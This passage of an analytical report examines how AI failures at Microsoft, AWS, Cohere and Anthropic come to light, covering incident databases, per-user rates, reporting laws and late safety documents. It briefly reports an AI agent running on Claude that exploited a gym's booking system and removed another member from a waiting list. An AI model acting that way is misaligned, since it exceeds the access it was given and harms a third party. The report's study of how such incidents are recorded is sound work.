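Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200 come closest to a broken public promise. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and had insisted on this principle for more than two decades. If the Guardian's account is right, Microsoft did not follow that principle for about three years, though it predates any of the company's promises about AI.

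Two other cases involve weaker commitments. Korman complained that Microsoft had not followed its published guide to handling reports of security flaws. In a trial in India, Microsoft bypassed a review process it had agreed with OpenAI, but it made its statement to the British government about that process almost a year after the trial.

None of the eleven cases clearly breaches the White House or Seoul commitments, which don't guarantee, for example, that an email assistant will respect a confidentiality label. A list of broken AI safety promises would therefore leave out most of these cases, including a critical flaw in one of the world's most widely sold business assistants.

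### Who discovered the failures

The table separates the people who noticed each problem from those who made it public.

| Case | Noticed by | Made public by | Time private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing trial in India | Users | Former OpenAI employee, through a journalist | About 19 months after a user complained |
| EchoLeak | Outside researchers | Outside researchers | About 5 months after they told Microsoft |
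| Copilot audit log | Outside researchers | Outside researchers | About 6 weeks after Korman's report, though Bargury had disclosed it a year earlier |
| Confidential emails | Customers | Journalists | About 4 weeks after customers noticed |
| Unit 8200 | Journalists and their sources | Journalists | About 3 years after the project began |
| Q Developer tampering | Outside researchers | Journalist, told by the hacker | 6 days after release |
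| Q Developer commands (2025) | Outside researcher | Outside researcher | Unknown |
| Kiro interruption | Employees | Journalists, told by employees | Less than 3 months |
| Q Developer flaws (2026) | AWS | AWS | Unknown |
| Terrarium | Outside researcher | CERT/CC | Unknown |
| Publishers' lawsuit | Publishers | Publishers, in court | Unknown |

Of the eleven problems, outside researchers noticed five, and journalists made five public, often with help from an insider. Only AWS both found a problem and was the first to announce it. Business customers were the first to notice only one problem, the fault with confidential emails.

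These figures make outsiders look more important than they are, because a fault that a company finds and fixes without disclosing it never appears in the table. Developers may well catch most of their own mistakes. Customers may also report many faults only to the developer.

These cases help show which kinds of failure become public. Researchers could test Copilot and Q Developer because both are widely available, and could read Terrarium's code. Several of the researchers also had a financial reason to look for flaws, since Aim, Zenity and Pistachio all work in security and benefit from the publicity of finding one in a famous product.

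None of these cases includes a report of a bank's AI agent paying the wrong person or an insurer's agent giving a client dangerous advice. Few such failures would become public under either the lower-risk or the lower-visibility explanation, so their absence from the table doesn't favour one over the other.

The companies' first statements were not always reliable. Microsoft wrongly denied using GPT-4 in India, and AWS's original bulletin didn't make clear that the tampered code had reached users. Both companies corrected themselves within days or weeks, but only after journalists had made the cases public. Anyone who relied only on company statements would have missed the Bing trial.

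## Incident databases and comparisons between similar cases

Eleven cases are too few to rank companies. Public incident databases hold thousands of entries, but most come from the news, so the databases miss many failures inside businesses. Comparing pairs of similar cases is another way to distinguish between the three explanations.

### How failures get into a database

The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near-harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a public report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether to include it and combine reports of the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in March 2025. By mid-November 2026, the database's incident numbering had reached 1,828.

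The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep around 10 that are either incidents, in which AI led to harm, or hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage is likely to become a separate entry, so a long-running story can count more than once.

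A missing safety report doesn't meet either database's definition of an incident, so the databases provide evidence about failed safeguards but little about broken promises to publish such reports.

A failure inside a bank gets into a database only if somebody tells an outsider about it, a journalist thinks it worth covering, and then a database editor or the OECD's software picks up the article. If a fifth of the remaining failures got through each step, fewer than one in a hundred would be recorded.

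A survey gives some idea of how much the databases miss. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 8% of organisations in a survey conducted with the consultancy McKinsey said they had experienced an AI incident in 2025. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents worldwide that year. At the survey's rate, 800 out of 10,000 similar organisations would have had at least one incident, more than twice the database's total. The organisations decided for themselves what counted, though, and many of the incidents may have been minor. The survey results also don't show whose models were involved.

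Companies have legal reasons to keep quiet about failures. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that a detailed written account of a failure is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public record. The database's editors have also tried to collect public responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

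The editors' interests also affect which incidents they record. Of the 148 incidents they added between May and July 2026, about 15 came from Kosovo because one editor, Daniel Atherton, had decided to search the local press there. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company. A similar search of trade magazines for bank software could make enterprise-focused developers look much worse within a few months.

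### How the databases assign responsibility

For each incident, the AI Incident Database lists a developer, which produced all or part of the system, and a deployer, which was responsible for it in use. If an insurer's AI claims agent runs on a Cohere model and leaks medical records, Cohere should appear as a developer and the insurer as the deployer. But Cohere will be listed only if news reports of the leak name it, and the insurer has little reason to mention Cohere.

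*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which reclassifies the same database, put the share at almost half across all years. Atherton told Booth that Meta "gets implicated" when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, while the tool that made the fake video goes unreported. Owning a famous platform can therefore add to a company's incident count even when another company's model made the video.

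The OECD's published method describes how software labels each event by harm, severity, country and industry. It includes no rule for dividing responsibility between a developer and its customer.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged these two databases with a third, AIAAIC, and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. They linked each incident to the organisations that provided or deployed the whole system, but not to the maker of a component such as a general-purpose model. Under this rule, the insurer's leak would be linked to the insurer and whoever built the agent. Cohere would appear only if it had built the agent itself.

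The same rule puts Copilot's failures under Microsoft's name. The AI Incident Database seems to do this too, at least in one well-known case. Its *OpenAI* page lists Microsoft as both developer and deployer of the Bing chatbot that threatened users in February 2023, and lists OpenAI among those harmed. This is some evidence against the idea that Microsoft's record is short because its failures are filed under OpenAI.

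### What the counts show

Allmendinger and colleagues published a ranking of the leading companies but exact totals for only a few. The others can be roughly compared by counting the names in the titles of incidents 1471 to 1592, which the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. The table includes titles that name a company's AI system, but not those in which the company or its employee was only the victim.

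| Company | Allmendinger and colleagues, to September 2026 | Titles naming its AI, out of 122 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Second, behind Google's parent Alphabet | 11 |
| xAI | X, the social network that hosts Grok, is fourth among private companies | 5 |
| Google | First, as Alphabet | 4, plus 6 for Waymo |
| Meta | In the top five listed companies | 3, plus 6 naming its platforms |
| Anthropic | Third among private companies | 1 |
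| Microsoft | In the top five listed companies | 1 |
| Amazon | In the top five listed companies, with 150 incidents | 0, plus 2 for Zoox |
| Cohere | Not among the leaders | 0 |
| IBM | Not among the leaders | 0 |

Amazon and Microsoft appear fairly often in incident databases when every kind of AI is counted. Together with Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, they account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to listed companies' filings. An older count by the software company Surfshark ranked Amazon fifth, with 24 incidents compared with OpenAI's 39.

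But most of this has little to do with selling language models to businesses. Amazon's 150 incidents include cases of AI systems injuring workers, and its two entries in the 2026 batch are for Zoox, its robotaxi company. Microsoft's only title is about an Australian newspaper article whose author had used Copilot without saying so. The premise that few safety lapses become public still looks right for the models and assistants that these companies sell to businesses.

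An entry also gives little indication of how many people were hurt. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The 12 matching entries for 2025 together represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases. One entry was based on OpenAI's statement about its own users, and a company that publishes such figures can end up with a worse record than one that never collects them.

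### Adjusting for the number of users

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use the product, and how often use leads to harm. Dividing the count by the number of users partly corrects for differences in use. In October 2025, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each announced how many people used their assistants, which allows a rough calculation of incidents per user.

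| Assistant | Titles in the 2026 batch | Users announced in October 2025 | Titles per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 11 | 800 million a week | 1.4 |
| Copilot | 1 | 150 million a month | 0.7 |
| Gemini | 3 | 650 million a month | 0.5 |

OpenAI's lead over Microsoft shrinks from eleven times to about two, and Microsoft moves ahead of Google. OpenAI's rate also looks too high because its figure is weekly and the others' are monthly. Copilot has only one title, so one more entry would put Microsoft level with OpenAI.

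The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic shrinks in a similar way when adjusted for users. In the 2026 forecast for the United States, ChatGPT has nearly seven times as many users as Claude. OpenAI has eleven titles to Anthropic's one, so its rate per user is about 1.6 times as high, and a second Claude title would make Anthropic's rate the higher one.

Cohere's clean record in this batch is almost no evidence that its products fail less often than ChatGPT. If each of its 300 customers had 5,000 staff using its models, that would be 1.5 million people in all. At ChatGPT's rate per user, the expected number of titles naming Cohere would be 0.02. Across the whole database, which is about 15 times as large, it would still be only about 0.3, so Cohere would probably have a clean record even if its products were as prone to recorded failures as ChatGPT.

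User counts are a poor measure of exposure for agents. An agent that approves payments for a bank could have only a dozen users but affect millions of people. A count of tasks, weighted by what each agent is allowed to do, would be much better, but developers don't publish one.

### What companies must report to authorities

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps because it doesn't depend on journalists, but so far it has added very little to what the public can see.

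California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary starting in 2027, but the summary will be anonymised, so it won't show whether Microsoft reported more incidents than OpenAI.

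The law also defines incidents narrowly. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the definition covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers. The 13-hour AWS interruption and Copilot's summaries of confidential emails would almost certainly not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has a similar scope.

The EU's AI Act has a broader reporting requirement. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 73 also requires companies to report incidents involving high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or credit decisions, to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement for anyone to combine or publish the reports. They also criticize the Act's definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that most people would call serious.

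Article 73 could matter a lot for enterprise-focused developers because it applies to the kinds of decisions banks and employers automate. It might let regulators see a pattern of failures across several customers that no single customer could see. Outsiders would learn of the pattern only if a regulator chose to act publicly.

In the United States, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would create a path towards federal incident reporting, beginning with voluntary reports. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, since they already have systems for sharing those and companies object less. Security incident reports would cover a flaw like EchoLeak but not a case in which an agent gives a claimant bad medical advice.

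Developers also share some information with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but little is known about how the companies use it.

Company filings with the SEC are public and carry legal liability, but a listed company has to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor. Of the 1,901 incidents Allmendinger and colleagues studied, companies had reported just 33 in their filings. Amazon had warned of the relevant type of risk in its filings before only 8 of its 150 incidents. Very large companies can leave out a great deal, because a failure that would be a disaster for Cohere may be too small to matter to Amazon's shareholders.

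### Anthropic and Cohere

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, yet among the privately held companies in Allmendinger and colleagues' data, only OpenAI and TikTok had more incidents. This suggests that selling mainly to businesses is not enough to keep a developer's failures from becoming public.

Anthropic disclosed some of the incidents on its record itself. Booth reports that in November 2025 the company announced it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code. Other incidents come from customers' use of its models. In May 2026 Claude reportedly produced invented quotations that ended up in a court filing about layoffs. The AI Incident Database also lists an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list.

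CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios later reported that the agency wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands could make more of Anthropic's internal records public, though they don't establish that the company did anything wrong.

Comparing the two companies shows that having mainly business customers isn't enough to explain Cohere's short incident record. The comparison can't identify the cause, because the companies differ in at least four other ways.

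Anthropic is much larger than Cohere. It reported $16.3 billion in revenue and is forecast to have 5.4% of American internet users, or more than 15 million people, many of them using Claude outside work. Cohere has 300 customers and bans personal use of its API. If both companies had the same rate of failure per user, Anthropic would have far more incidents.

Anthropic's models are also more capable than Cohere's. This gives criminals who want help with a cyberattack good reason to choose Claude over Command A, and journalists are likely to care more about what the most capable models can do. Greater capability could therefore increase both the number of serious failures and the chance that each becomes public.

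Anthropic has also promised more. The Future of Life Institute's experts could criticise it for weakening its promise to pause development, but Cohere's framework contains no such promise. This supports the idea that developers that promise less have fewer promises to break, but it can't explain the invented quotations or the gym's waiting list.

Anthropic looks for problems and publishes many of them. This makes a lapse more likely to become public without changing how often lapses occur. A developer that has never announced an attack on its customers may have had none, or may not have been looking for them.

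Mistral, a French developer, is a closer match for Cohere in some respects. It sells to businesses, releases open-weight models and trails the leading laboratories. The Future of Life Institute probably graded Mistral because its index needs at least one European company, and Axios reported the failing grade. The index already included several North American companies, and Cohere, which is Canadian, received no grade and no such headline. This is a rare case in which scrutiny differed because of geography rather than how carefully either company behaved.

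Mistral objected that its customers decide how to deploy its models and can add their own safety controls. Cohere could make much the same argument. Unlike Mistral, Cohere had published a safety framework by the time of SaferAI's ratings, and Mistral also offers a chatbot to consumers. The comparison can't show that Cohere would also have failed, but it does suggest that one of the main reasons Cohere has no bad grade is that nobody graded it.

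### Late and missing safety documents

Broken promises to publish should be easier to compare, because the release and publication dates are public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card until 16 April, 22 days later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, 42 days later.

Both delays attracted criticism. In April, Fortune described Google's missing report as an apparent violation of the company's public promises. In August, TIME reported that 60 British politicians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without documentation.

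Amazon published its full severe-risk reports on its Nova models about two months after launch, a longer delay than for either of these model cards. If the length of the delay determined the amount of criticism, Amazon should have received the most.

The omissions differed, however. Amazon published model cards and technical reports, and only a separate, more detailed account of its tests for severe risks came late. Google and xAI had at first published no model card. Gemini and Grok also had far more users than Nova, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the most capable models in the world, so a missing report on it gave the public more reason to worry.

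IBM's missing safety framework is a clearer test. By December 2025, the framework was ten months overdue. This was a longer delay than Google's or xAI's and a more obvious breach than Amazon's, but SaferAI did not include IBM in its list of companies without a framework.

Cohere and Microsoft offer less to compare, because Cohere published Command A's technical report within weeks of launch and many of Microsoft's MAI models may not need a risk rating.

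The evidence about coverage comes from well-known stories about Google and xAI, not from a systematic search of a news archive, so it can't show how many journalists wrote about Amazon or IBM. A fair test would compare models of similar ability and search the same archive for each developer's name alongside "model card", "safety report" or "safety framework" in the 90 days after each release or deadline. Without such a test, the Amazon comparison only weakly supports the lower-visibility explanation, and the IBM case supports it somewhat more strongly.

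### Microsoft's consumer and business products

Comparing two products from the same company controls for many of the ways Anthropic and Cohere differ. Microsoft's size, fame, public promises and lawyers are much the same whether a fault affects a person using Bing at home or a hospital using Copilot.

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to the public in early February 2023. The AI Incident Database dates the chatbot's threats against users to 14 February, about a week later, and lists seven reports of the incident. Another entry, about false statements in long conversations, lists six reports. Users had posted screenshots, and journalists could try the chatbot themselves.

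Serious faults in the business version of Copilot took longer to become public. The fault involving confidential emails took about four weeks, and EchoLeak took five months. The gaps in the audit log may be the best example, because Bargury's original disclosure attracted too little attention to get them fixed.

Bing's threats were unpleasant but seem to have caused little lasting harm. The audit log fault could have hidden data theft at any organisation that relied on the log. If attention depended on potential harm, the fault should have received more than the threats did.

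This comparison fits the lower-visibility explanation better than the databases' totals do, but the type of customer wasn't the only difference between the cases. A chatbot that threatens people is more newsworthy than a missing log entry, whoever uses the product. Bing was also one of the first products of its kind, and by 2025 strange behaviour from a chatbot was no longer news. Researchers delayed publishing EchoLeak to protect customers, as they would probably have done for a similar flaw in a consumer product.

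Workplace AI failures can attract plenty of attention, depending on the subject. The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page links 34 reports to an experimental hiring tool that Amazon built between 2014 and 2017, which reportedly ranked women lower after learning from a decade of résumés, mostly from men. That is nearly five times as many reports as for Bing's threats, even though Amazon built the tool for its own recruiters. Discrimination against job applicants is easier to explain than a faulty audit log, which mainly worries administrators, and it affects people outside the company.

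Safety lapses in consumer products can also stay hidden. In the Indian trial of Bing, users could see the chatbot's odd behaviour, but the public learned that Microsoft had skipped the safety board's approval only when a former OpenAI employee revealed it.
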